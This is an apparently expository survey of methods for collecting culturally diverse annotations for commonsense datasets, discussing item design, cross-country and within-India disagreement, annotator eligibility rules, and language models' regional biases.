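# Collecting Culturally Diverse Annotations for Commonsense Datasets

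## Whose common sense a question tests

A commonsense dataset is a collection of questions about everyday life that researchers use to train or test AI systems, chiefly language models. Most of the answers can't be looked up in a reference book, so an answer counts as correct because the people who built the dataset, or people they recruited, judged it correct. Anyone who writes, answers, rates or checks material for a dataset is an annotator. An item is one test question with its context, its answer options and its correct answer, called the gold answer. The wrong options, which are meant to be tempting, are distractors. The gold answers for all the items form the answer key.

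Builders of later cultural datasets have borrowed the format or reworked the questions of three English-language datasets from 2018 and 2019. One of these, CommonsenseQA, draws on ConceptNet, a database of linked everyday concepts. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They showed each worker one concept and three others related to it, and asked for questions that only one of the three would answer. For example, the concept "river", shown with "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", led to a question about where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The gold answer is "waterfall", and the distractors are "bridge", "valley", "pebble" and "mountain". The finished dataset has 12,247 items. Ten of the 122 question writers wrote more than 85 percent of the questions.

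In one Social IQa item, Alex has spilled the food she just prepared all over the floor, and the test-taker must choose whether she will next want to taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. In *Social IQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) let a majority vote of Mechanical Turk workers decide the gold answer (here, mopping up) and discarded items without a majority. Half of the candidate distractors were correct answers to a different question about the same scene, such as what Alex needed to do beforehand, so they read as naturally as the right answers.

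*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) tests physical know-how. Annotators wrote a goal, a solution that works and a similar "trick" that fails. One goal is to separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle. The solution is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and release, so that suction lifts the yolk. In the trick, the cook keeps pushing instead.

Suction lifts a yolk in any kitchen, but other items in the same datasets depend more on where the reader lives. PIQA also has an item about making a hard-shelled taco, in which the filling goes into the shell, not onto it. The physics is the same everywhere, but a reader who has never seen a taco shell has little to apply it to. CommonsenseQA has a question about what audiences clap for. Talmor and colleagues analyzed 100 of the dataset's items and found that 15 percent involved a social convention.

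### Cultural commonsense and its neighbors

AI researchers have usually described common sense as what most people know. Palta and Rudinger (2023) objected in *FORK* that this leaves open who counts as "most people". They pointed to a well-known 1975 description of a standard restaurant visit, which included leaving a tip, although diners in many countries do not tip. This cultural bias comes from who builds the datasets. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) observed in *Broaden the Vision* that annotators from a few regions, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, had built most existing commonsense test sets.

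Cultural commonsense is everyday knowledge that is widely shared within one culture and differs in others. Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, give the example of wedding dresses, which are typically red in China, India and Vietnam but not in Italy or France. Another example is the belief that visitors bring a gift, which they attribute to Romania, Japan and Russia but not to the United States or Finland. People seldom say such things aloud, because they assume the listener already knows them.

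Physical facts, by contrast, don't depend on who the annotators are. A dropped object falls wherever they live. Questions about a country can also test encyclopedic knowledge instead of common sense. In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) contrast "mountains are high", which is common sense, with the height of Mount Fuji, which people look up. They found two signs of commonsense knowledge especially telling, namely that people can get it from their own experience and that it rests on mutual belief alone. Three expert annotators sorted 100 items from CommonsenseQA and 100 from its successor, CommonsenseQA 2.0. By their count, about 27 percent of the first dataset and 56 percent of the second was not common sense, give or take roughly ten percentage points for each. Builders of cultural questions can easily make the same mistake by asking, for example, what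 year a country became independent. A foreigner with an encyclopedia will do better on that question than many citizens.

The boundary between common sense and facts one looks up is not sharp. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) uses the side of the road on which people drive as an example of cultural variation, but this is also set by written law, which Do and colleagues would class with things one looks up. Madhusudan and colleagues set out to exclude questions about government policy but kept one about whether Indian drivers may have tinted windows. A workable test is whether an ordinary resident would know the answer without ever having looked it up. The question about the side of the road easily passes this test, but the one about tinted windows may not.

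### One soup question in three forms

Palta and Rudinger built FORK, a dataset of 184 two-option questions about eating utensils, tipping and other food customs. The best example is soup, which, according to the answer key, people drink before the main dish in the United States and after it in China.

| Form | Question | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | While eating, when does one drink soup? | Before the main dish (United States) or after it (China) |
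| Implicit | While eating, when does one drink Cantonese seafood soup? | After the main dish |
| Explicit | While eating in China, when does one drink soup? | After the main dish |
| Explicit | While eating in the United States, when does one drink soup? | Before the main dish |

The forms differ only in their cultural marker, a word that places the question in a culture. An explicit marker names the country or a well-known city in it. An implicit marker is a local name or object, here the Cantonese soup. The test-taker then has to know the Chinese custom and also recognize the soup as Chinese, so a wrong answer could come from a failure at either step. An unspecified question (Palta and Rudinger call it "underspecified") has no marker, so an American and a Chinese diner can give opposite answers and both be right.

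The unspecified form therefore can't be used to mark a single answer right or wrong, but a model's answers to many such questions can show a bias toward one culture. Palta and Rudinger gave 31 of these questions to seven language models of the BERT generation, all small by present standards. Six of the seven chose the American answer more often than not, one of them 90 percent of the time.

### A wrong key and a missing context

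"Before the main dish" would be the wrong gold answer to the explicit Chinese question. Chinese annotators would reject it, and correcting the answer would fix the item. If the unspecified question had the same gold answer, an American annotator would accept it and a Chinese annotator would reject it, each with good reason. Changing the answer would only make it wrong for Americans instead. The builder has to add a cultural marker to the question or store a separate gold answer for each culture. If neither is possible, the builder can drop the item.

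Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, studied the same problem in factual questions. The answer to their question about when states were last created is 1996 in Nigeria and 1959 in the United States. The simplest fix they tried was to add the place to the question. They also noticed that annotators often reject such questions because they disagree about which place is assumed, so to get enough of them, Zhang and Choi had to remove place names from existing questions. But when all the annotators come from one country, they can agree on an answer because they all assume the same place, and the item then enters the dataset as if it were universal common sense.

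Disagreement alone does not tell a builder which fault an item has, but annotators' reasons help. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 sentence pairs by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations, without names, and judged whether each one made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their explanation. The remaining labels counted as legitimate variation, even when they conflicted. The annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations, but 188 of the 500 pairs had at least one label that counted as an error.

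The method should carry over to cultural items. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also recorded what the other three annotators thought of each explanation, but filtering by those judgments is riskier across cultures. Three Americans might well reject a sound Chinese reason for drinking soup last. The check in CommonsenseQA gathered no reasons. Two workers tried each question, and it was kept if at least one picked the gold answer, so the disagreement of a lone worker with a different custom went unrecorded.

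### Where an annotator's background enters

Background can enter a dataset when someone chooses the topics, words the questions, answers them, writes the distractors or validates the finished items.

The choice of topics decides who can take part. Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020), in *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*, surveyed people in the United States and India about rituals. They ruled out Passover because it makes no sense to ask a Hindu or a Muslim about their Passover customs, and chose six occasions found nearly everywhere, including weddings, funerals and birthdays. Changing a single noun can also fit a question to a particular culture. Acquaye, An and Rudinger (2024), in *Susu Box or Piggy Bank*, changed "coins" to "pennies" for American readers and "pesewas" for Ghanaian ones. Answers differ even when the topic and wording suit everyone.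 Acharya and colleagues suggest that most Americans would expect a wedding to take a few hours, while many people in India would set aside several days.

Distractors, the wrong answers in a multiple-choice question, get less attention than the questions and right answers. For a dataset of questions about film stills from four world regions, Yin and colleagues had people familiar with each region write the questions and right answers, but an algorithm picked the wrong answers from an older dataset built mainly on Western films. Mixing sources this way may let a test-taker find the right answer by eliminating those that look foreign. To prevent this, the guidelines for *Macaron* (2026), a multilingual dataset in which local annotators fill in question templates, require distractors that are plausible within the same culture.

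Which questions pass validation depends on who checks them. FORK's first author wrote its questions from web searches, blogs and travelers' guides, and two people each from China, India and the United States then answered them. The two Americans always agreed with each other. The two Indians agreed on only 76 percent of their questions; they differed over tipping, which annotators said varies across the country. The Chinese validators remarked that some practices were untrue of their own regions but true elsewhere in China, so two validators from other provinces might have passed different questions. Regional differences are not limited to food. Madhusudan and colleagues found that only 39.4 percent of the everyday questions that had an agreed answer in each of five Indian regions had the same answer in all five.

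### Question quality and answer validity

A cultural commonsense dataset can have flawed questions or a flawed answer key, and each needs its own check. Question quality means that a question is clear, relevant to the culture, and answerable by its ordinary members. Answer validity means that the answer key matches what those members believe.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) sets clarity requirements for any commonsense item: every option should be grammatical and coherent, the question should help determine the answer, and the gold answer should fit substantially better than the distractors. Small changes in wording also matter. Madhusudan and colleagues changed "When visiting new parents, what gift is typically brought?" to a question about the most common gift given to new parents, which no longer ties the gift to a visit. Only a member of the culture can judge relevance with any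 confidence, and annotators for *Macaron* flag and skip any template that does not meaningfully apply to their culture.

A question that ordinary people should be able to answer cannot require expertise. The instructions in *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026) define common sense as what an average adult could be expected to know without formal education or technical training. Bisk and colleagues applied a similar standard to PIQA by discarding items on which annotators disagreed, which often removed items whose answers were correct but required specialist knowledge, such as woodworking terms. Discarding such items is reasonable, but in a culturally mixed group of annotators the same rule would also remove questions about customs, such as the soup question.

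Physical and cultural items have different standards of validity. Physics determines what happens to the egg yolk, whatever the annotators believe, while the right time to drink soup depends only on the habits and expectations of the people at the table. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, likewise treat common sense in general as a system of beliefs that members of a community mutually uphold. They argue that a high score on an ordinary test shows only that a model resembles the test's designer.

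Their own study had no answer key. They recruited 2,046 people on Mechanical Turk to rate a collection of 4,407 statements, about 23 people per statement, and asked each person whether they agreed and whether they thought most other people would. Everyone who rated the statement that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic expected most others to agree with it, but only 89 percent agreed themselves. Annotators for *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* answer the same two questions. For a cultural item the second question is often the better one, because a person can report a custom without following it. It works only if the annotator knows whether "other people" means those in the town, the region or the whole country. Some statements also have no consensus. Of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed with it, so a single gold answer would have hidden the fact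 that the other nine did not.

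## How much answers differ between and within countries

Two groups of people rarely give identical answers to a long list of questions, even if they all come from the same town, because some people misread a question or answer carelessly, and some questions have more than one reasonable answer. To show that cultural background changes answers, a researcher therefore has to find more disagreement between groups from different cultures than between groups formed without regard to culture. Several studies have found differences between countries or regions, but not all of them made this comparison.

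### The same sentence in the United States and India

An American who reads that a boy is hitting a ball with a bat will probably think of baseball, and an Indian of cricket. SNLI, a widely used English dataset, labels "The kid is playing in a baseball game" as a valid conclusion from such a sentence. Huang and Yang (2023) use this item in *Culturally Aware Natural Language Inference* to show how an answer can depend on the reader's country.

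Huang and Yang built a dataset, CALI, to measure how often this happens. Each item pairs a short text with a statement, and the three labels are those of *VariErr NLI*: the statement follows from the text, contradicts it or does neither. Huang and Yang looked for customs in research on the two countries, in Wikipedia and in online forums where people from different countries meet. The topics included tipping, table manners, weddings and bargaining. ChatGPT drafted most of the texts and statements. Huang and Yang edited the drafts and removed the names of people and countries, which left the items unspecified, like the soup question without a country. They kept three statements for each of 900 texts, which makes about 2,700 pairs.

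In one text, a customer leaves the waiter a tip, and the inference to judge is that the customer was satisfied with the excellent service. This inference is weak in the United States, where tipping is customary, and stronger in India, where it is optional. In another text, the advice is to wash your hand and the spoon because you eat the rice dish "with it". Americans commonly eat rice with a spoon and Indians with the hand, so they may disagree about what "it" refers to.

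Mechanical Turk workers, 125 in the United States and 35 in India, rated each statement on a five-point scale from very likely false to very likely true. Huang and Yang collected at least five ratings per pair, converted them to the three usual labels and took a majority vote in each country. They set aside the 30 percent of pairs on which neither country reached 75 percent agreement. The American and Indian labels differed on about 30 percent of the remaining pairs.

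Huang and Yang mostly chose customs that were likely to differ between the United States and India, although they added some that the two countries probably share. A different selection would have given a different rate, so this rate does not estimate how often Americans and Indians disagree in general.

Careless work is not an obvious explanation for the gap. Workers first had to pass a test, which about half of them failed, and 15 percent of the later items were control questions with clear answers. The Americans got 87 percent of these right and the Indians 84 percent. To check whether unclear wording could be responsible, Huang and Yang also had both groups label 50 texts from a collection of sentences that are ambiguous for reasons unrelated to culture. Only 10 percent of these texts received different labels in the two countries.

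Chance is harder to rule out. If three of five Indian workers choose one label and two choose another, the next five might well reverse the result. The 75 percent rule limits this problem in only one of the two countries, because the other country's vote can still be close. The Indian pool was also small. If every pair had five ratings from each country, the average Indian worker supplied about 390 ratings, compared with 108 for the average American, so the habits of a few people could affect much of the Indian answer key. Huang and Yang did not report how often two groups of Americans would have disagreed with each other.

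### Comparing countries with random groups

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) presents CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 online posts in English. For each post, five people from each of Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, the United States and South Africa judged whether it was hate speech, and the majority answer in each country became that country's label. In all, 1,061 annotators took part. All five countries had the same label for 56.2 percent of the posts, and pairs of countries agreed on 78.8 percent on average.

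To find out how much of the disagreement was ordinary variation between individuals, Lee and colleagues drew two random groups of five from the 25 judgments on each post, regardless of nationality. They took a majority vote in each group and checked whether the two votes matched. They repeated this for the whole dataset 100,000 times. The groups agreed on 81 percent of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, so about 95 percent of the runs would fall between roughly 79.4 and 82.6 percent.

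| Groups compared | Posts with the same label | Distance from the random average |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and United Kingdom | 83.7% | 3.2 standard deviations above |
| Two random groups | 81% | none |
| Average of the ten country pairs | 78.8% | about 2.6 standard deviations below |
| Singapore and South Africa | 74.0% | 8.4 standard deviations below |

Country clearly affected the answers, but the raw figures overstate the effect because random groups also disagreed. On average, two countries disagreed on 21 percent of posts, compared with 19 percent for two random groups. Even Singapore and South Africa exceeded the rate for random groups by only seven percentage points. The 56.2 percent figure can't be compared in this way because Lee and colleagues did not report how often five random groups would all agree.

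The random groups are an imperfect baseline because each could contain people from several countries, so some of their disagreement was cultural. A cleaner test would compare two groups from the same country, but it would need ten annotators per country for each post instead of five.

Two other factors may help explain the low agreement between Singapore and South Africa. Lee and colleagues recruited annotators in Singapore through Tictag, and those in South Africa, Australia and the United Kingdom through Prolific. The platforms may attract different kinds of people. The difference in platforms can't explain everything, because the American annotators came from Mechanical Turk and still agreed with the British slightly more often than random groups did. Agreement within each country was also lowest in Singapore and South Africa. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect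 and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.34 in Singapore and 0.35 in South Africa, compared with 0.46 in the United States. When people within a country are divided, its majority label is less stable and will match other countries' labels less often, whatever the cultural distance.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, offer a way to correct for this. They divide the agreement among members of a group by the group's agreement with everyone else:

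group association index = agreement within the group ÷ agreement with people outside it

A value near 1 means that members agree with each other about as much as they agree with outsiders. To test whether a higher value could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the annotators' demographic profiles, keep the ratings fixed and recalculate the index. If shuffled groups often score as high as the real one, the higher value is weak evidence that agreement is related to group membership.

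A commonsense study needs the same control because its researchers also collect a few answers per country and reduce them to one gold answer. Two panels from the same city could therefore end up with different gold answers. Lee and colleagues suggest extending their work to commonsense reasoning, but their 81 percent figure applies only to hate speech annotation. Hate speech annotators choose between two labels and so often agree by chance, while people who describe a custom in their own words can give dozens of different answers.

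The reasons for disagreement also differ. Two of Lee's coauthors examined 400 posts on which countries disagreed and attributed 44.3 percent of the disagreements to ambiguity, often sarcasm, and 37.5 percent to subjectivity, such as personal bias on divisive topics. By contrast, someone asked when people drink soup has to report a habit and doesn't need to take a side.

The choice of material affects the result in both kinds of study. Lee and colleagues took 980 posts from an older, largely American collection and used terms that local people had identified as hateful to gather 600 more from the other four countries. Average agreement between countries was 80.5 percent on the older posts and 76.2 percent on the new ones.

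### Five regions of India

Madhusudan and colleagues built the INDICA dataset to measure how much answers differ between regions of one country. They took eight areas of everyday life from a standard anthropological list and divided them into 39 topics, such as greetings and keeping valuables safe. For each topic, they wrote three to eight sample questions, had GPT-4 write more in the same style and reviewed the results by hand. This left 611 questions.

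The researchers recruited five participants on Prolific from each of North, South, East, West and Central India. All had spent more than half their lives in their region. Each participant answered all 611 questions in October and November 2025, for a total of 15,275 answers. The questions were spread over 41 forms that took at least 20 minutes each. A question had a gold answer for a region only if at least four of the region's five participants gave the same answer. The researchers kept the 515 questions that had a gold answer in at least one region.

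Of the 515 questions, 132 had a gold answer in all five regions. For 52 of those 132, or 39.4 percent, the answer was the same everywhere. For the other 80, people agreed within every region but not across all of them. The paper's abstract describes 39.4 percent as a share of all questions, but 52 is only about 10 percent of 515.

Agreement looks higher between two regions than among all five, because a single region with a different answer is enough to break five-way agreement. North and Central India gave the same answer to 68.3 percent of the questions for which both had an answer. South and East India had the lowest agreement of any pair, at 60.1 percent.

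The areas of life differed widely.

| Area | Questions kept | Same answer in all five regions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and transport | 53 | 12 | 22.6% |
| Education | 58 | 8 | 13.8% |
| Clothing and adornment | 59 | 8 | 13.6% |
| Communication | 47 | 6 | 12.8% |
| Interpersonal relations | 86 | 9 | 10.5% |
| Finance | 53 | 4 | 7.5% |
| Food | 50 | 3 | 6.0% |
| Festivals and rituals | 109 | 2 | 1.8% |

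These are shares of all the questions kept in each area, so they are comparable to the overall 10 percent, not to the 39.4 percent. A share can be low because regions have different customs or because people within a region did not agree on an answer. The order is still plausible, since national rules make traffic more uniform, while festivals are often regional. When asked about games at the harvest festival, participants in the South named jallikattu, a bull-taming sport, and those in Central India named kite flying.

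### When two answers count as the same

The headline figure depends heavily on how strictly one matches answers. On the most common gift for new parents, the gold answer was jewelry in the North, bangles in the South, clothes in the East and West, and jewelry and sweets in Central India. Bangles are jewelry, so the answers from the North, South and Central India overlap, but Madhusudan and colleagues counted two regions as agreeing only if their answers described exactly the same practice. Under this rule, "silk" and "silk and cotton" are different answers to a question about fabrics for celebrations.

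GPT-4o first judged whether answers matched, and two of the researchers then reviewed every case. They overrode the model in 7.6 percent of the judgments within a region, 28.9 percent of those between two regions and 24.5 percent of those across all five. Within regions, they added matches about as often as they removed them. Between two regions, they removed 634 matches and added only two.

Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o reported too much agreement between regions. This is partly because its instructions were to report agreement if any idea in one region's answer matched any idea in the other's. The reviewers applied a stricter rule, so many of their corrections may reflect the difference in rules rather than model errors, and the paper does not separate the two.

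The appendix table of corrections covers 106 questions with gold answers in all five regions, though the main text gives the number as 132. GPT-4o found a common answer to 75 of the 106 (71 percent), but only 49 (46 percent) were left after the reviewers' corrections. Most of the everyday knowledge on which each region agreed was therefore national by GPT-4o's looser standard but regional by the reviewers' stricter one.

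The instructions given to GPT-4o set a looser standard for agreement within a region than between regions. Within a region, four participants only had to mention the same idea, whatever else they wrote, and the reviewers changed few of these judgments. This difference makes regions look more united internally and more different from each other. The rules for festivals have a similar effect. They treat *godh bharai* in the North and *valaikappu* in the South as different customs, although both are ceremonies for a pregnant woman. A dataset builder who asked what families do during a pregnancy might reasonably have counted them as one custom with two names.

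The two reviewers agreed perfectly, but both saw GPT-4o's judgment next to the answers. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a clear standard than if they had seen only the answers.

### From five people to a region

Five people can show that a custom exists in a region, but they are much weaker evidence of how common it is. If a custom must be reported by at least four of five participants to count, one that 80 percent of a region follows will be missed about a quarter of the time. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the East had the fewest gold answers (276, against 354 in the West) because it is more diverse. Its five participants may also just have happened to have less in common.

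The regions are large and varied. South India, as the researchers define it, consists of eight states and territories with several major languages, so a panel of five could not include someone from each state and territory. Recruiting through Prolific favors Indians who speak English and spend time online. The researchers did not examine religion, caste, gender or the difference between city and countryside. If all five participants from a region shared a religion, for instance, they could easily agree on a festival that many people in the region do not celebrate.

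Madhusudan and colleagues did not compare the regions with random groups, which would mean repeatedly regrouping the 25 participants into five random groups and applying the same rules. If the real regions reached agreement more often than the random groups, and also differed more in what they agreed on, geography would be the likely reason. The four-of-five rule already gives some protection against chance differences, because four people will seldom agree by chance on an answer that few others in their region share. It protects less when several answers are common everywhere. For example, families across India might give new parents both clothes and jewelry, and which gift four participants happened to mention could vary from panel to panel.

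The wording may also have encouraged local answers. Every question began with "In your region" to remind participants to draw on local knowledge. This helps find regional customs, but some participants may have looked for something distinctive when the ordinary answer was the same everywhere. One sample question given to GPT-4 asked for the most unusual form of local transport, one that might not exist in other regions. Another asked which side of the road people drive on, which should have the same answer throughout India. The mix of such questions affects the final percentage.

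Using GPT-4 to propose both the topics and the questions adds some uncertainty. It was prompted for knowledge that at least 70 percent of a cultural group would share, but it could only estimate what met that threshold. Customs that are rare in its training data were less likely to come up, and manual review is better at removing poor questions than at noticing missing ones. People gave the answers, so the regional differences did not come from the model. But nobody chose the 611 questions as a representative sample of Indian life, so 39.4 percent is not an estimate of how much common sense Indians share.

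In the Global Study of Everyday Norms, a much larger survey, more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviors were in each of ten situations. There were about 280 participants per society, and most were students. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports that the ratings differed between societies but that the order of the behaviors, from most to least appropriate, was similar. These results differ from INDICA's partly because of the form of the questions. People in two countries may both consider it inappropriate to laugh at a funeral and still give different answers about what to wear to one.

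### Language models on regional and national customs

Madhusudan and colleagues tested eight language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since overtaken by newer ones. The models answered each question for a named region, and another model compared the replies with the gold answers. Only 13.4 to 20.9 percent of replies were fully correct, but the grading was severe, and a reply with accurate information beyond the gold answer counted as only partly correct. This was the only fault in 89 of 100 partly correct replies by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between 10.6 and 17.8 percent of replies were completely wrong, which better indicates how often the models contradicted the participants or missed the point.

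A second test used 79 questions about Indian practices, each with at least three different regional answers. The models chose the most suitable answer without being told which region each came from. On average, they chose Central Indian answers 37 percent more often than chance would predict, North Indian answers 21 percent more often, and West Indian answers 27 percent less often. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the large amount of Hindi text online and the influence of Hindi-language film are partly responsible. The test treats an even spread across the options as unbiased, although the regions have unequal populations. Still, a dataset builder who asks a model for "the Indian answer" should expect it to favor some regions over others.

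More recent models also have trouble predicting differences between countries. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the average ratings in the 90-society survey. Their predictions varied less than half as much between societies as the survey ratings did. The models were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter about a given behavior, with an average correlation between predicted and actual ratings of 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behavior such as talking or reading a newspaper. A model that underestimates these differences is unreliable for deciding whether an item needs separate answers for different countries.

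### When a country is too coarse a unit

Most researchers divide people by language, which is even rougher than dividing them by country. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of research on culture and language technology, found that 72.8 percent of the papers it covered used language as their main stand-in for culture, 22.2 percent used a country or region, and 5 percent used something else. Language can be a misleading stand-in. In the survey of everyday norms, Algerians and Saudis filled in the same Arabic questionnaire but gave different ratings. None of the four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested reproduced that difference, whether asked in English or Arabic.

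*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) draws on anthropology to argue that national borders are the product of politics, colonization and migration and do not enclose uniform cultures. One of its examples is a dataset that groups Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Customs can also cross borders without being universal in either country. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) criticizes an earlier dataset for not making clear whether a practice was limited to certain communities in Egypt or extended to communities in other Arab countries. To find out, the dataset's builders would have to ask people in those other countries as well as split Egypt into regions.

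*IndoCulture* (2024) covered differences within a country before INDICA did, drawing on local people in eleven Indonesian provinces, from Aceh in the west to Papua in the east. Smaller units do not solve the problem by themselves, because a province can be as divided as a country and each further division requires more annotators.

The group association index is one way to test whether a unit is too coarse. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied it to a dataset in which 4,309 people from 21 countries, sorted into eight cultural regions, rated how offensive social media comments were. The index was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North America, so people in these regions agreed with each other noticeably more than with outsiders. It was 1.04 for the Indian cultural sphere and 1.00 for the Sinosphere, the region of Chinese cultural influence, and neither value differed reliably from chance.

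Agreement within these last two regions was also low in absolute terms, so the values near 1 do not show worldwide agreement and more likely reflect groups with different views within each region. In the Sinosphere, the index was 2.2 for people over 50 and 0.4 for those between 30 and 50. These are ratios of very small numbers, so the exact values are unreliable, but they suggest that age mattered more than region. Judging offensiveness is also a different task from judging common sense, and people who disagree about an insult may still agree on commonsense questions such as when to serve soup.

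Researchers can also group people by their answers. Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, infers shared beliefs from how people's answers agree. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) applied an extended version to perceptions of leadership and found that demographic traits alone did not account for the resulting groups. Such groups are harder to recruit than, for example, people from Kerala, because a dataset builder cannot advertise for people who share an unknown set of beliefs.

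The right unit depends on the topic. A country is too coarse a unit for a question if annotators disagree across the country but agree within regions, religions or age groups. If they also disagree within every group, the question may be unclear or the custom may vary from family to family, and smaller units will not help. If annotators from two countries agree as often as two panels from one country do, the countries may not need separate answer keys for that topic. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest starting with a varied group of annotators who all rate the same items, and using the results to decide which differences matter for later recruitment. For a dataset about India, such a pilot would be especially useful for festivals, because all five INDICA regions gave the same answer to only two of 109 festival questions.

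## Recruiting and screening annotators by cultural background

Once dataset builders have chosen a country or region, they must decide who can answer questions about it. Candidates may have been born there, live there now, speak the language or have parents from there, but many meet only some of these conditions. A woman who grew up in Accra and has lived in London for 20 years may remember how funerals used to be held but not know how mourners send money today. Builders settle such cases with an eligibility rule, which determines whose customs the answer key can include.

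### Eligibility rules

Most screening rules count the years an annotator has lived in a country. Annotators for *JuICE* (2026), a test of whether language models can spot cultural errors, had to have spent at least half their lives in the country they represented and to speak both its main language and English. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, required annotators to have lived in the country for five of the last 15 years. A rule can also combine nationality with residence before age 18, which selects people by where they grew up.

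In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) also considered annotators' family background. They had GPT-4o generate everyday knowledge about China, Indonesia, Japan, England and Egypt, and two people from each country judged the results. Each judge had to have lived in their country for ten years and have two native parents living there. In *BANGLASOCIALBENCH*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about manners and forms of address in Bangladesh. Their annotators were six lifelong residents, four Muslim and two Hindu.

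Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) selected annotators by language for *CulturALL*, a set of 2,610 questions about practical situations in 14 languages. They accepted native speakers, as well as near-native speakers who had lived and studied among native speakers for more than five consecutive years.

| Rule | Project | Lets in | Shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality and residence before 18 | – | Emigrants who left as adults | Immigrants who arrived as adults |
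| At least half of one's life in the place | *JuICE*; Madhusudan and colleagues (more than half) | Young people who left recently | Older people who left in early adulthood |
| Five of the last 15 years in the country | Miao and colleagues | Recent emigrants and recent arrivals | Anyone who left more than ten years ago |
| Ten years' residence, both parents native | Tonga and colleagues | People whose ten years were in childhood | Children of immigrants |
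| Lifelong residence, four Muslims and two Hindus | Sijan and colleagues | A religious minority | All emigrants; smaller religious groups |
| Native speaker, or long study and residence | Lin and colleagues | Foreigners who learned the language | Local people who mainly speak another language |

The half-a-life rule treats emigrants differently depending on their age. A 20-year-old who left the country at 11 passes, although she has never rented a home or arranged a funeral there, while a 60-year-old who left at 29 fails despite having lived there as an adult. Recent residence matters more for questions about how people pay in shops, and a childhood in the country matters more for questions about playground games. Dataset builders who ask both kinds of question could reasonably use a different rule for each.

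Rules about descent are most likely to exclude minorities. Requiring two native parents excludes the children of immigrants, who may have known no other country. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026), which collected judgments about pictures of social behavior in 16 countries, screened annotators by country and in some cases by ethnicity, such as East Asian. That filter might exclude a Uyghur citizen of China. *VideoNorms* (2025) used screening questions about whether people had grown up with one language and considered themselves monocultural. All three American and all three Chinese annotators answered yes to both. The pool therefore included none of the many people in China who grow up speaking Cantonese, Tibetan or another language as well as Mandarin.

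Sijan and colleagues reserved places for Hindus, a minority in Bangladesh, because the answers to their questions can depend on religion. For example, Bangladeshi Muslims typically call their mother's sister *khala*, while Hindus call her *mashi*. In many of the questions, the only sign of religion is a person's name, which is an implicit cultural marker like the Cantonese soup. Two of the six annotators were Hindu, a much larger share than in the population, but the four Muslims could still outvote them on every question under a simple majority vote. A quota therefore helps only if the answer key also records each group's answers separately.

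None of the rules in the table mentions rural people, but English and schooling requirements keep many of them out. Tonga and colleagues required English and a secondary school diploma, and all ten of their annotators had university degrees. Several example questions in *BANGLASOCIALBENCH* specify an urban setting. Specifying the setting is an easy way for a dataset builder without rural annotators to be honest about whom the data covers, because it limits the question to people the annotators know.

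*CulturALL* shows the weakness of recruiting by language. Eleven of its 15 annotators were native speakers, and the other four were Chinese nationals who handled Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese. The published profiles list five years' residence for the English annotator, one for the Japanese annotator and none for the other two, so none of the four clearly met the project's own rule. Long study can teach someone to write good Korean, but it is a poor substitute for the experience of growing up or renting a home in Korea.

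Native speakers can also come from the wrong country. The only Arabic annotator was Moroccan, although the dataset uses Saudi Arabia to represent Arabic speakers. Arabic speakers from different countries can differ, as Algerians and Saudis did in the survey of everyday norms.

### Emigrants and outsiders on the same questions

Strict screening rules make recruitment slower and more expensive, so it matters how differently the excluded people would have answered. Researchers could test this by giving the same commonsense items to residents of a country and to emigrants from it. No such study seems to have been published, or at least none is easy to find.

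Miao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from a study of whether language models give temperatures in Celsius to a French user and in Fahrenheit to an American. To check their test conversations, they used CloudResearch's Connect platform to recruit people with experience of ten countries, most of whom now lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. These people read a conversation with two hints about the user's country, such as a French shop and a French phone number. They then looked at a picture, for example of a thermometer, and answered in units that suited the user.

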